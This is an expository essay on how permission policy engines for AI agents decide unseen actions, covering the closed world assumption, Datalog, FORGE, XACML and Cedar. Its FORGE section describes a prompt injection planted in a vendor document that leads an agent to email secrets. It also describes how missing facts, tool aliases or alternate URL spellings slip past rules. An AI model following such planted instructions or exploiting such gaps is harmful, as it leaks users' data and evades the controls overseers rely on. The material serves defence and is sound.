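# The closed world assumption in learned permission policies for autonomous agents

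## Unseen actions, permission and the closed world assumption

A permission policy decides which actions an autonomous agent may take. Before the agent reads a file, sends an email or pays an invoice, a program called a policy engine checks the proposed action against a set of rules and permits or denies it. Administrators can write those rules by hand or have a learning program derive them from examples, typically a log of past requests and the decision on each. The engine must also decide on requests that do not appear in the log. It usually does this with the closed world assumption, a principle from logic and database theory that treats a statement as false if it cannot be derived from what is known.

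The agents in question are mostly large language models that can call tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) defines a tool as a function that an agent can call to access, analyse or modify something outside itself, such as a file system or a website. An email tool, for example, lets an agent send a letter as well as draft it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) attributes much of the difficulty of controlling such systems to timing. The user states a goal, and the agent chooses the specific operations later, as it gathers information, so nobody can determine them from the program's code beforehand. The paper also distinguishes what an agent is able to invoke from what it is permitted to invoke, since having an email tool installed does not give an agent permission to write to everyone.

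An *action*, or request, is one thing an agent asks to do: a tool call with its arguments and context. A *policy* is a set of rules plus a *default decision*, which applies when no rule matches. Under *default deny*, which the access control literature calls a closed policy, the policy engine refuses every action that no rule matches. Under *default permit*, or an open policy, it allows every such action. Either default can produce errors. A *false permit* allows an action that the policy should have denied, and a *false denial* blocks an action that it should have permitted.

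Agent software can allow unlisted actions by default, deny them by default, or ask someone. Users of the coding agent Claude Code write allow, ask and deny rules, according to the documentation from Anthropic, its maker. When no rule matches a tool call, a mode setting determines what happens. In the developer kit's default mode, the call goes to a function that the developer supplies, and in dontAsk mode it is denied, according to Anthropic's page on permission modes. The bypassPermissions mode allows every remaining call, and Anthropic's *SDK Permissions* advises against using it in production. A developer can therefore switch from denying all actions that the rules don't mention to allowing them by changing one setting, without editing any rules.

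### An office agent with twenty requests

The running example is an agent in a small office. It has four operations (read, edit, share and delete) and five folders (drafts, reports, budget, personnel and archive), which makes twenty possible requests. If asked, the office manager would allow eight of them: reading everything except personnel, editing drafts and reports, sharing reports, and deleting drafts. Nobody has asked the manager about most of the twenty. The log from the agent's first week contains five requests that the manager permitted and two that the manager denied.

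| | drafts | reports | budget | personnel | archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | permit (in log) | permit (in log) | permit | deny (in log) | permit |
| edit | permit (in log) | permit (in log) | deny | deny | deny |
| share | deny | permit (in log) | deny | deny | deny |
| delete | permit | deny (in log) | deny | deny | deny |

The five logged permissions are *positive examples* and the two logged denials are *negative examples*. The other thirteen requests are *unseen*, meaning they do not occur in the evidence used to learn the policy. The manager would allow three of the thirteen (reading the budget, reading the archive and deleting drafts) and refuse the other ten.

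A policy can decide an action that never appears in the log. Suppose it contains a rule that permits reading any folder except personnel. Reading the budget is not in the log, but the rule matches it, so the engine never reaches its default. An action is *uncovered* only when no rule matches it. *Coverage* is the share of actions that at least one rule decides, and the default decides the rest. A policy that copies the five logged permissions one by one covers 5 of the 20 requests. Replacing its two entries for reading with the general rule raises that to 7.

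An action that appears in the log can also be uncovered. For example, a learner that discards any log entry with a single occurrence, as probable noise, may leave "share reports" without a rule. Learners also differ in how broadly they generalise, and the errors made by an overly broad rule do not depend on the default.

### Four kinds of novelty

The most obvious kind of unseen action is a new tool. The Model Context Protocol, the leading open standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a server (a small program that packages tools) change the tools it offers over time, so an agent may find an operation that did not exist the day before. Stein counted about 4,888 public tools for this protocol in January 2025 and about 177,000 in February 2026, when 62% of newly published servers showed signs of help from an AI coding agent. Stein warns that when agents build tools for other agents, the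 supply may grow beyond what people can oversee.

An agent can also call a familiar tool with new arguments. With a narrow tool, the new argument may only be another folder or recipient. With a general-purpose tool, such as one that controls a web browser or runs arbitrary code, the arguments determine nearly everything of interest about the call. Such tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the sixteen months that Stein studied, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads were of servers that could change things as well as read them. Rules fit these tools badly because a rule that names the browser tool covers every website, while one that names a single address covers almost nothing that the agent will request next.

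A request can also repeat an earlier one exactly and still be new because of what happened before it. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with authority to buy a single item that delegates the job to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two items. In the office, the log contains a permission to share the reports folder, but sharing it just after the agent has copied salaries into a report is a different act. An engine whose rules check only the operation and the folder cannot distinguish the two.

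Finally, the engine may lack a fact about the action. The agent's permission to share the archive may depend on whether the archive contains medical records, and perhaps nobody has recorded that. Recorded facts also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and accepted arguments stay the same.

The default decision applies only to requests that no rule matches. A request to use a new tool usually falls into this group, but a new sequence of previously permitted requests does not. Each request in the sequence matches an existing rule, so the engine permits it however strict the default is.

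### Reiter's definition

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, defined the closed world assumption for programs that answer questions by deduction. A database, in this setting, is a set of facts and if-then rules. A *ground atom* is the simplest statement one can make in it, a relation applied to named things with no variables left over, such as permitted(read, drafts). The database *entails* an atom when the atom follows from the facts and rules by ordinary logic. The assumption then comes down to a single operation:

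> For every ground atom A that the database does not entail, add "not A" to the database.

Queries are answered from the enlarged database. Reiter gives the example of an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse will conclude that the flight does not connect them. The airline does not have to list flights that do not exist, which saves considerable storage. In another of Reiter's examples, four teachers and three students make twelve possible pairs. Four facts record who teaches whom, and ruling out the remaining pairs explicitly would take eight more. Asking who does not teach student B returns nobody under ordinary logic, since no stored fact excludes any teacher, but under the closed world assumption it returns c and d, the two teachers with no entry for B.

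Under the *open world assumption*, a statement that one cannot derive is unknown, neither true nor false. Policy systems also differ in how they treat such statements. Halpern and Weissman, in *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, compare UNIX file permissions with their own policy language, Lithium, in a case with no facts and no rules. When asked whether Alice is forbidden to read a certain file, UNIX returns yes, because nothing permits her to. Lithium returns no, because neither a prohibition nor a permission follows from an empty set of facts and rules. Lithium's result better reflects what the policy establishes, but an agent needs a decision, so an engine that works under the open world assumption still needs a default or a person to turn "unknown" into one.

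Reiter states explicitly that the closed world assumption presumes "we know everything about each predicate of the domain", so someone who is unsure whether teacher a teaches student C is not justified in using it. An airline meets this condition for its own flights because it knows all of them. The office log may record everything the agent asked for, but it leaves out much of what the manager would allow.

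Programs rarely write out the added negations. Instead, they use *negation as failure*, which means they try to derive P and conclude "not P" if the attempt fails. The textbook chapter *Complete Knowledge Assumption* (artint.info) works through the procedure and points out that learning more can remove an earlier conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. For example, if the manager adds a permission to read the budget, the earlier conclusion that the agent may not read it no longer holds. In the same way, one further positive example is enough to overturn any refusal that rests on the default.

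The closed world assumption can also make a consistent database inconsistent. Suppose the manager remembers clearing either the budget folder or the archive folder for sharing, but not which one, and enters "permitted(share, budget) or permitted(share, archive)". The database entails neither half, so the assumption adds the negation of each, and together these contradict the entry. Reiter's example has the same form, "P or Q" with no information about which is true. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the database would then entail that every action in the office is both permitted and prohibited.

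Reiter states as a theorem that a consistent Horn database remains consistent after the closed world step. In a Horn database, every clause has at most one positive part, as in "if these conditions hold, then this action is permitted". A model of a database is a way of marking every atom true or false that satisfies the database. Keeping as true only the atoms that are true in two models of a Horn database gives another model, because if a rule's conditions hold in both, so does its conclusion. Doing this across all the models gives a smallest model, in which exactly the derivable atoms are true. Every negation that the closed world step adds is true in this model, so the enlarged database is consistent. The construction fails for "P or Q", because one model makes only P true and another makes only Q true. No atom is true in both, and "P or Q" is false when neither P nor Q is true. Reiter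 credits the link between smallest models and the closed world assumption to the logician Maarten van Emden.

Most permission rules happen to have the Horn form, which is one reason the closed world assumption causes so little trouble in everyday access control. The Horn result guarantees only that the policy is consistent, and a consistent policy can still give the wrong answer about the budget.

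### The target predicate sets the default

Halpern and Weissman begin with an ambiguous policy, "only librarians may edit the on-line catalog". It may permit librarians to edit the catalogue, or it may only forbid everyone else to, leaving open whether librarians need further clearance. Whoever turns such a sentence into rules has to choose a *target predicate*, the relation that the rules are about. For a permission policy, the candidates are "permitted" and "forbidden". Under the closed world assumption, this choice determines how the policy treats every action that its rules don't cover.

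In the first case, the predicate is "permitted", and the office agent's five logged permissions are entered as facts of the form permitted(operation, folder). The database entails only these five atoms, so the closed world assumption adds "not permitted" for each of the other fifteen requests and the engine denies them, which is default deny. Twelve of these denials are correct. The other three, on reading the budget, reading the archive and deleting drafts, are false denials. There are no false permits.

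If the target is instead "forbidden" and the engine starts from the two logged denials, the same step adds "not forbidden" for the other eighteen requests. The engine then permits all eighteen, a policy known as default permit. The manager would allow eight of these requests. The other ten are false permits, including sharing and deleting the personnel folder, and there are no false denials.

The same log and rule of inference can therefore produce either 3 errors or 10, and the errors are of opposite kinds. The zeros in these counts depend on the log containing no mistakes. If the manager had once approved a request by accident, the permit list would have included that false permit. The totals of 3 and 10 are specific to this office, where the manager would refuse most of the unseen requests. In a more permissive office, they could be reversed.

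The textbook chapter gives an everyday example of the same choice. A user describes an electrical installation by listing the switches that are up and the circuit breakers that are broken. Any unlisted switch counts as down, and any unlisted breaker counts as working. If the designer had asked for the working breakers instead, any breaker the user forgot would count as broken. artint.info recommends the original arrangement because it spares people from stating the obvious, but people may not agree on what is obvious about permissions.

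Reiter proved that purely negative entries in a consistent Horn database do not affect closed world answers. When the target is "permitted", the manager's two denials are such entries, because the engine would have refused requests to read personnel and delete reports anyway. A bare permit list therefore makes no use of negative examples, just as a bare deny list makes no use of positive ones. Negative examples become useful when a learner generalises, since they mark where a broad rule must stop.

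Somebody has to pick either "permitted" or "forbidden" as the predicate to close and define the other as whatever remains, because closing both brings back the contradiction. Suppose the database includes the rule that every action is either permitted or forbidden, which is surely what an administrator wants. For reading the budget, neither can be derived from the log, so the closed world assumption adds both "not permitted" and "not forbidden", and the database becomes inconsistent, just as it did with "P or Q". Writing the two defaults as rules doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an action is permitted unless one can derive that it is forbidden, and forbidden unless one can derive that it is permitted. The textbook chapter treats this circular pattern in the abstract. The rules imply only that the two statements have opposite truth values, not which one is true.

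The same choice arises for the facts that rules use as conditions. Halpern and Weissman consider a rule that lets Alice apply for a loan unless her credit is bad, and an engine that checks for bad credit in her credit report. Alice has bad credit but does not submit the report. Because the engine cannot derive that her credit is bad, it assumes that it is not and grants permission. Default deny for the policy as a whole does not prevent this, because a rule has matched. In the office, a rule that permits sharing any folder without a "confidential" mark would release the archive if nobody had marked it. If the rule instead required a "cleared for sharing" mark, a missing mark would lead to refusal. Default deny therefore protects only to the extent that the rules' conditions do not treat missing information as grounds for permission.

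### Weak and strong permission

Philosophers and legal theorists faced this problem before policy engines existed. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, long treated "permitted" as shorthand for "not forbidden". The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright objected in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter available from the Gifford Archives, that no lawgiver can list all possible acts. New kinds of act appear as skills and institutions develop, and there are always many acts that the lawgiver has never thought about. Those acts are not forbidden, but it would be odd to say that the lawgiver has permitted them.

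Von Wright therefore distinguished two senses of permission. An act is *weakly* permitted if it is not forbidden. It is *strongly* permitted if the authority has also subjected it to a norm, roughly by considering the act and deciding to allow it. Every strong permission is therefore also a weak one, but the reverse need not hold. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the example of house rules that allow both keeping and not keeping a cat but contain nothing about bobcats, so keeping a cat is strongly permitted and keeping a bobcat only weakly.

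Default permit grants weak permission, and a permit list is an attempt to write down the strong permissions. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) defends this distinction against some logicians' doubts that it is needed, on the grounds that express permissions in law make exceptions to prohibitions. The Australian credit statute it analyses forbids anyone to engage in credit activities and then permits licence holders to do so. If permission were only the absence of a prohibition, the licence clause would have no effect. The paper also shows that weak permission can arise from a conflict between rules. If one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park, another obliges emergency vehicles to enter it, and neither has priority, the paper's logic derives neither the prohibition nor the obligation for an ambulance. Entering and staying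 out are therefore both weakly permitted. A policy engine that treats unresolved conflicts as "no rule applies" and then falls back on default permit would behave the same way.

Treating every unmentioned action as forbidden also causes problems. Halpern and Weissman imagine a hospital that wants to check its own policies against government regulations. If the regulations list only what is permitted and everything else counts as forbidden, the hospital breaks the law whenever it lets nurses park in Lot A, because no regulation mentions the car park. Under default deny, an administrator cannot tell from the policy which actions an authority has ruled out and which it has never considered.

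*From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer division for agents whose designer writes down a finite set of permissions and expects it to settle everything. Explicit permissions are those the designer states, implicit permissions follow from the explicit ones by inference, and tacit permissions are mere absences of prohibition. In the office example, reading drafts is explicitly permitted. Reading the budget is an unseen action, but it is implicitly permitted if the policy contains the general rule about reading. Under the bare deny list, sharing the personnel folder is only tacitly permitted.

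Whether a log entry is evidence of strong permission depends on how the system ran when it recorded the entry. If the manager reviewed each request, a permission in the log records a decision. If the old system permitted actions by default, the log shows only that nobody had forbidden the action, and a learner that treats such entries as positive examples will write rules that grant strong permission to actions no one considered.

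Von Wright also asked how to close a normative order so that every act has a status. One way is to add the rule that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, which requires no list of acts. The opposite rule, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, fails if the order permits neither sending a letter nor refraining from sending it, because both would then be forbidden, which is impossible. Von Wright therefore restricts this rule to doing, so that refraining is always allowed. Policy engines work the same way, because they check tool calls and never the absence of one. Default deny is coherent for an agent as long as doing nothing is always an option.

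### A new operation and the closed list of things

Reiter's definition covers "every ground atom", which also assumes a complete list of the things atoms can be about. The 1977 paper provides this list by giving each type (teacher, student, city) a set of names. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) separates the closed world assumption from two other assumptions it is added to. *Domain closure* means that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist, and *unique names* means that different names stand for different individuals.

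Agent tools can violate the unique names and domain closure assumptions. If someone installs a tool called "remove" that does the same thing as "delete", unique names fails. A deny list entry against deleting reports does not match a call to remove them, so the call goes through under default permit. Under default deny, the engine refuses the call because the alias has no permission to inherit. Domain closure fails as soon as the office gains a new operation.

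Suppose the office adds the action *publish*, which puts a folder on the public website, and the manager would allow it only for reports. This adds five requests, one per folder, to the existing 20. Strictly, the earlier closed world step gave no result for them, because "publish" was not yet on the list of names. An engine still returns a result, in effect by adding "publish" to the list and repeating the step. Depending on the target predicate, all five requests come out as "not permitted" or all five as "not forbidden". Default deny makes one error, refusing to publish reports, while default permit makes four, including putting the personnel folder on the website. Over all 25 requests, the permit list now has 4 errors and the deny list has 14.

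Even if a manager had completed the permit list on Monday, it would have been incomplete on Tuesday, although no one had altered a rule. The problem is worse for a policy learned from a log, because no log from before the change, however long, can contain an example of publishing.

The closed world assumption can be applied to only part of a database. In *Towards a logical reconstruction of a theory for locally closed databases*, a database has "windows of expertise", areas for which one of its relations is complete. The assumption holds inside these windows, and outside them a statement that can't be derived stays unknown. Suppose the office manager vouches only that the log contains every permitted edit and every permitted share. Applying the assumption to those two operations correctly denies seven of the thirteen unseen requests. The other six stay unknown: reading the budget and the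 archive, and deleting anything except reports. The manager would allow three of these and refuse three, so allowing all six or denying all six would get half of them wrong. The five publishing requests are outside both windows, so they also stay unknown until somebody decides on them.

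## What policy engines decide when no rule applies

When the office agent asks to publish a folder, the policy engine has to return a verdict even though nobody has decided about publishing. The verdict depends partly on the rule language, which determines what the engine treats as false, and partly on a last step that turns the statements derived from the rules into "permit" or "deny". Many engines write their rules in Datalog, a small logic language developed for querying databases. Halpern and Weissman list half a dozen access control languages built on variants of it.

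### Datalog rules and the fixed point

A Datalog program consists of facts and rules. A fact is a ground atom such as ordinary(drafts). A rule has a head and a body, with the sign ":-" between them, which means "if". Commas in the body mean "and", and capital letters stand for variables. The office could cover most of its reading requests with a single rule:

```
ordinary(drafts).   ordinary(reports).
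ordinary(budget).   ordinary(archive).
permitted(read, F) :- ordinary(F).
```

The rule is that the agent may read F if F is an ordinary folder. The engine substitutes each folder for F and derives four permissions. The permissions for the budget and the archive never appeared in the log.

A rule can also use its own head as a condition, which lets it follow a chain of any length. Suppose the manager marks the personnel folder confidential and wants the mark to spread to every folder that receives a copy of its contents. The agent copied salaries into the budget and later copied part of the budget into a report.

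```
confidential(personnel).
copied(personnel, budget).   copied(budget, reports).
confidential(F) :- copied(G, F), confidential(G).
```

An engine can evaluate this program in rounds. In round one, the rule applies to the copy from personnel to budget and adds confidential(budget). That new atom lets the rule apply to the second copy in round two, which adds confidential(reports). Round three adds nothing, so the engine stops at a *fixed point*, a set of atoms to which no rule can add anything. The process must end because a program with five folders can add at most five atoms of the form confidential(F). Without negation, the order in which the engine tries the rules doesn't affect the result. The fixed point is the smallest model that Reiter's theorem on Horn databases relies on, and the engine treats every atom outside it as false.

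### Negation as failure and explicit negation

Rule bodies may also contain negated conditions. Datalog engines read these as negation as failure, so "not P" holds if the engine cannot derive P. The manager might allow the agent to share reports as long as they contain nothing confidential:

```
shareable(reports).
permitted(share, F) :- shareable(F), not confidential(F).
```

The order of evaluation now matters because the engine has not yet derived confidential(reports) before round one. If it tested "not confidential(reports)" then, the test would succeed and the agent could send out the salaries. *Stratified negation* prevents this by sorting the relations into layers, or strata. A rule may use relations from its own layer or a lower one, but it may negate only those from a lower one, and the engine completes each layer before it starts the next. In the example, "confidential" is in the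 lower layer and "permitted" is in the upper one. The engine therefore finishes spreading the marks first, finds that reports is marked confidential, and derives no permission to share it.

Stratified Datalog does not allow the circular pair of defaults "permitted unless forbidden" and "forbidden unless permitted", because each relation would have to be in a lower stratum than the other.

A failed derivation is weaker evidence than a finding that P is false. A standard example in logic programming concerns a bus driver at a railway crossing, who could follow either of these rules:

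```
cross :- not train.
cross :- track_clear.
```

The first uses negation as failure. If the driver has not looked, or the signal is broken, the program contains no fact about a train, so the driver crosses. The second requires a positive finding that no train is coming, so a driver with no information does not cross. Some logic languages have a special sign for this *explicit negation*, and the program must derive an explicitly negated statement like any other. Plain Datalog has no such sign, but a separate relation such as "track_clear" has the same effect.

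Negation as failure treats a fact as false when it cannot be proved, and whether this is dangerous depends on the rule. The rule "wait :- not track_clear" makes a driver wait unless the track is known to be clear. The risk arises when a rule grants permission because no danger has been recorded, as when the office permits sharing any folder that isn't marked "confidential".

### Open and closed policies in one system

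Jajodia, Samarati and colleagues (2001) observed in *Flexible support for multiple access control policies* that existing access control models and their enforcement mechanisms were each based on one specific policy, usually the closed one, so the default was fixed. Their Flexible Authorization Framework (FAF) lets administrators set the default by writing rules.

FAF derives permissions and prohibitions separately. As Halpern and Weissman explain, it does so by giving every action a positive and a negative form, so that a statement that someone can do the negative action "delete" means that they are forbidden to delete. Further rules then turn the derived permissions and prohibitions into decisions. In a simplified form, using the office's relations, a closed policy needs the first of these rules and an open policy needs the second:

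```
grant(A, F) :- permitted(A, F).
grant(A, F) :- request(A, F), not forbidden(A, F).
```

The engine refuses whatever it cannot grant. Because both defaults are ordinary rules, an administrator can limit each of them to part of the system. For example, the office could have an open policy for reading and a closed policy for everything else:

```
grant(read, F) :- folder(F), not forbidden(read, F).
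grant(A, F) :- permitted(A, F), A != read.
```

Given the seven log entries as facts, this policy lets the agent read every folder except personnel and grants the three logged permissions for editing and sharing. Its only error in the twenty requests is refusing to let the agent delete drafts. A uniform default deny made three errors on the same log, and default permit made ten. The five publishing requests fall under the closed rule, so the engine refuses them all, which is wrong only for reports. The split does well here because the manager happens to allow most reading. It would do badly in an office with four confidential folders, and the administrator could not tell this from the log's two denials.

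An engine that derives permissions and prohibitions separately can derive both for the same action. In FAF, the policy writer is supposed to add an overriding rule for such cases, such as one that forbids the action. Halpern and Weissman object that people rarely mean to permit and forbid the same thing. A contradiction usually indicates a mistake, and an overriding rule resolves the contradiction without alerting the person who made the mistake.

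### Requests that first-order logic leaves undetermined

Halpern and Weissman's own language, Lithium, is a fragment of first-order logic and allows a third outcome. Each policy has the form "for all x, if f holds, then t is permitted (or is not permitted) to do t′", where f can be any condition the fragment allows. A separate formula E, the *environment*, describes the facts and may not mention permission at all. For policies p₁ to pₙ, the definitions are:

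t is permitted to do t′ if E, p₁, …, pₙ together entail Permitted(t, t′), and forbidden to do t′ if they entail not Permitted(t, t′).

If policies both permit and forbid an action, they are inconsistent. If they do neither, they do not regulate the action. For example, a library rule might say that librarians may edit the catalogue and nobody else may. If the environment contains nothing about whether Alice is a librarian, neither half of the rule applies, and the policy leaves her edits unregulated. A Datalog engine with the rule "forbidden to edit if not a librarian" would forbid her to edit because it could not derive that she is a librarian.

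The difference matters when organisations combine their policies. Halpern and Weissman imagine a group of libraries that want common rules, but one lets minors check out adult books and another does not. If every library can write down only what it permits, merging the lists never reveals this conflict, because permitting everything is consistent with every list. If each library instead forbids whatever it does not list, almost any difference between two lists becomes a conflict, as it did when the hospital compared its policies with the regulations.

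The third outcome has drawbacks. In unrestricted first-order logic, no algorithm can always determine whether policies entail a permission, so Lithium limits how policies use negation and equality to make answers quick to compute. An engine also needs a default. Halpern and Weissman show how to reproduce the UNIX default by adding a step to Lithium that treats an action as forbidden whenever the policies do not entail permission for it. An administrator can then see which refusals come from the policies and which from the added step.

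### From facts to a verdict in FORGE

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies Datalog to agents based on language models. Its system, FORGE, treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and checks each tool call or web request before it takes effect. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document that contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads a sensitive file and tries to email its contents.

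FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a node in an *event graph*, with an arrow from each event to any later event that may have depended on it. When the agent tries to send the email, FORGE suspends the call until the policy engine has received the whole history behind it. It then assembles facts about the action, the identity and roles of the user behind it, and the relevant part of the graph. These facts include that the email goes to an external recipient, that the vendor's document is untrusted, that the internal file is sensitive, and that the email depends on both.

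The engine next applies the rules until it reaches a fixed point. Two recursive rules spread the labels "tainted" and "has_secret" along the arrows, just as the confidential mark spread from folder to folder, so both labels reach the email. Another rule then derives a denial:

```
deny(A) :- external_send(A), tainted(A), has_secret(A).
```

FORGE looks for deny(A) first. If it finds it, it blocks the action, even if the engine has also derived allow(A), and returns the reasons to the agent. This order of priority is called *deny-overrides*. If FORGE finds only allow(A), it lets the action proceed. If it finds neither, it applies a default decision set by the deployment, not the Datalog policy. Two offices with identical rules can therefore reach opposite decisions on publishing if their defaults differ.

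The two policies that Palumbo and colleagues tested in this setting show why the default has to be adjustable. The first uses allow rules based on security clearances. The agent may read files at or below its own clearance, and may write only to recipients whose clearance is at least as high. These rules restrict the agent only if the default is deny. The second policy is the rule above against mixing untrusted input with secrets. Because it contains only a denial, the agent could do nothing unless the default were permit.

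The FORGE tests covered three setups, the clearance policy at two clearance levels and one other policy, with five trials of each. FORGE stopped every attempt to send out secrets, and the agent completed every harmless task. With only a prompt telling it not to leak data, the same agent sent top-secret plans to the attacker in all five trials. Five trials with one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, give only a rough idea of how often a prompt fails. FORGE's blocking depends on the facts its policy uses, not on how the model behaves.

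### When a fact is missing

FORGE uses the closed world assumption in two places. Palumbo and colleagues apply it first to the facts, so a true fact that nobody recorded has the same effect as a false one. Whether this blocks or allows an action depends on how the rule uses the fact. The assumption can also determine the verdict, through the default, when no rule covers an action.

One of their rules denies a protected call that lacks approval:

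```
deny(A) :- protected_call(A), not has_approval(A).
```

If a supervisor approved the call but the record never reached the engine, the engine derives a denial and FORGE blocks the call. The denial overrides both a default of permit and any matching allow rule. If the missing fact is instead the arrow from the vendor's document to the email, the engine can no longer derive that the email is tainted, so the rule against sending secrets does not apply. If any allow rule covers external email, the secrets go out even when the default is deny.

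A rule can use such a fact in four simple ways. The table shows the verdict when the fact is missing and no other rule matches the action.

| Rule | What the engine derives | Verdict under default deny | Verdict under default permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny if tainted | nothing | deny | permit |
| Deny if not approved | deny | deny | deny |
| Allow if approved | nothing | deny | permit |
| Allow if not tainted | allow | permit | permit |

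The default affects only the two rules without a negation. If the policy also contains a broad allow rule, "deny if tainted" leads to permission under both defaults.

Real rules often combine these forms. In an airline customer service test, one FORGE rule denies a cancellation if the system has recognised a certain reason for it in the conversation, the agent has retrieved the booking, and the engine cannot derive that cancellation is allowed. A missing "cancellation allowed" fact therefore leads to a refusal, but if the system fails to recognise the customer's reason, the rule does not apply and the agent may cancel a booking that the airline's policy protects. Policies can also take facts from classifiers, which are programs that estimate, for example, how likely a text is to be malicious. Datalog cannot represent probabilities, so a score just below the threshold produces no fact.

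When a policy engine refuses a request because an approval is missing, the agent can often get the approval and try again. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a drug safety system whose agents need a supervisor's approval in each session to query a database of drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With it, the engine blocked 40 requests, after which the agents registered for approval and tried again. All 15 final answers were correct in both conditions, and the average run took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 without it. When a taint fact is missing, however, the email is sent, and no refusal prompts anyone to correct the error.

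FORGE therefore errs on the side of recording too many dependencies. It treats each message from a language model as dependent on every message in the history that the model received, even those it did not use. This can cause needless refusals, but a missing dependency can hide an attack. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never runs once the engine has derived a denial, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts describe events faithfully. They acknowledge that the second condition can fail when a monitored program starts several tasks at once internally, because the engine may then decide before all the events have arrived.

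How much harmless work is lost depends on how the rules treat untrusted data. AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads, and all the runs compared here used its built-in defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. With this defence alone, a GPT-4o agent completed 83.7% of the harmless tasks and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Adding a policy that refused consequential actions once untrusted text had entered the context cut task completion to 33.2% and attack success to 0.6%. Palumbo and colleagues' alternative policy checks where each argument of a call came from and whether the user asked for the action. With it, the agent completed 62.5% of the tasks and 0.9% of attacks succeeded. The alternative thus recovered more than half of the lost work, while attack success rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

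### Four decisions in XACML

XACML, a standard XML-based language for access policies, distinguishes between finding no matching rule and failing to evaluate one. In OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a *policy decision point* evaluates the rules, and a *policy enforcement point* guards the resource and acts on the result. The decision point can return Permit, Deny, *NotApplicable* if no policy matches the request, or *Indeterminate* if it cannot reach a decision, for example because of an error.

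Each rule has an effect, either Permit or Deny, and may have a target and a condition that limit when it applies. If both hold, the rule returns its effect, and if either is false, it returns NotApplicable. If evaluation fails, a Deny rule returns Indeterminate{D} and a Permit rule returns Indeterminate{P}, where the letter shows the effect the rule could have returned. A policy that could have returned either Permit or Deny gets Indeterminate{DP}.

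These labels matter most when a *combining algorithm* merges the results. Under deny-overrides, a single Deny decides the outcome. If no rule returns Deny, but a deny rule fails to evaluate and another rule returns Permit, the result is Indeterminate{DP}, because the failed rule might have returned Deny. If the failed rule is a permit rule instead, the result is Permit, because that rule could not have changed it. FORGE has no equivalent, because Datalog treats any fact that cannot be derived as false.

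Two other algorithms always return either Permit or Deny. *Deny-unless-permit* returns Permit if any rule does and Deny otherwise, while *permit-unless-deny* returns Deny if any rule does and Permit otherwise. Both ignore errors. Under permit-unless-deny, a request can therefore be permitted because the rule that would have denied it failed for lack of an attribute. The risk with deny-unless-permit is that a matching permit rule overrides a matching deny rule. An office that wants denials to take precedence and unmatched requests to be denied can combine its rules with deny-overrides and place the resulting policy inside a policy set that uses deny-unless-permit. OASIS notes that deny-unless-permit is particularly useful at the top level. XACML also has a first-applicable algorithm, which evaluates rules in order, as many firewalls do.

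Without such an outer layer, the enforcement point determines the default. A *deny-biased* enforcement point blocks everything except a Permit, and a *permit-biased* one allows everything except a Deny. The standard doesn't define how the base type handles NotApplicable and Indeterminate. If an XACML policy doesn't mention publishing, a request to publish may therefore be allowed or blocked, depending on software that the policy's author may never have seen.

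OASIS strongly advises against treating NotApplicable as Permit unless every application writes its requests in exactly the form the policies use. Web servers accept several spellings of the same address, such as one with percent codes in place of letters or "/../" in the path. A deny rule written for one spelling doesn't match a request in another, just as the office's entry against deleting reports didn't match a call to "remove" them. The advisory part of the standard even states that an enforcement point must deny access without an explicit Permit, which conflicts with the definition of the permit-biased type in the binding part.

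XACML policies can treat missing information differently for each reference to an attribute, through a setting called MustBePresent that is false by default. When it is false, a missing attribute gives an empty collection, and a match against an empty collection is false, as it would be in Datalog. When it is true, the result is Indeterminate. The decision point can also return a list of the missing attributes, so that the enforcement point can look them up and resubmit the request. The list may not include an attribute that the request already supplied, which prevents an endless exchange.

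XACML's MustBePresent setting may explain an apparent disagreement about negation. Halpern and Weissman, writing about an earlier version of XACML, consider two policies, one letting Alice play if she is good and the other letting her play if she is not. In first-order logic she may play, because one of the conditions must hold. They report that in XACML she may play only if the environment specifies which one holds. OASIS warns that a missing attribute can satisfy a negated condition, as Alice's unreported bad credit did in the loan example, and that people may be able to suppress the attribute through privacy controls. If MustBePresent is true, an unknown attribute makes both of Alice's rules Indeterminate, which fits Halpern and Weissman's account. If it is false, a missing attribute gives an empty collection and a negated test on it succeeds, which fits OASIS's warning.

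Negative conditions can go wrong even with complete attributes. In another of OASIS's examples, everyone in an engineering department except secretaries may change the source code. The department merges with another whose staff include "administrative assistants", who do the same work as secretaries. Nobody updates the rule, so the assistants can change the code. OASIS recommends avoiding negative rules where possible, although it kept them in the language because they are sometimes very efficient.

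The comparison below uses XACML 3.0. A recommendation from the telecommunications body ITU (2024) is technically equivalent to version 3.1, and OASIS has drafted version 4.0.

### Cedar and rules that raise errors

Cedar, Amazon's policy language, leaves less to the administrator. According to Cedar's security documentation, the engine denies a request unless an explicit permit policy evaluates to true. If any forbid policy also evaluates to true, the engine denies the request regardless of the permits. With no policies at all, it denies everything. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the same behaviour for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running AI agents. If the office agent ran there, each publishing request would fail until somebody wrote a permit for it.

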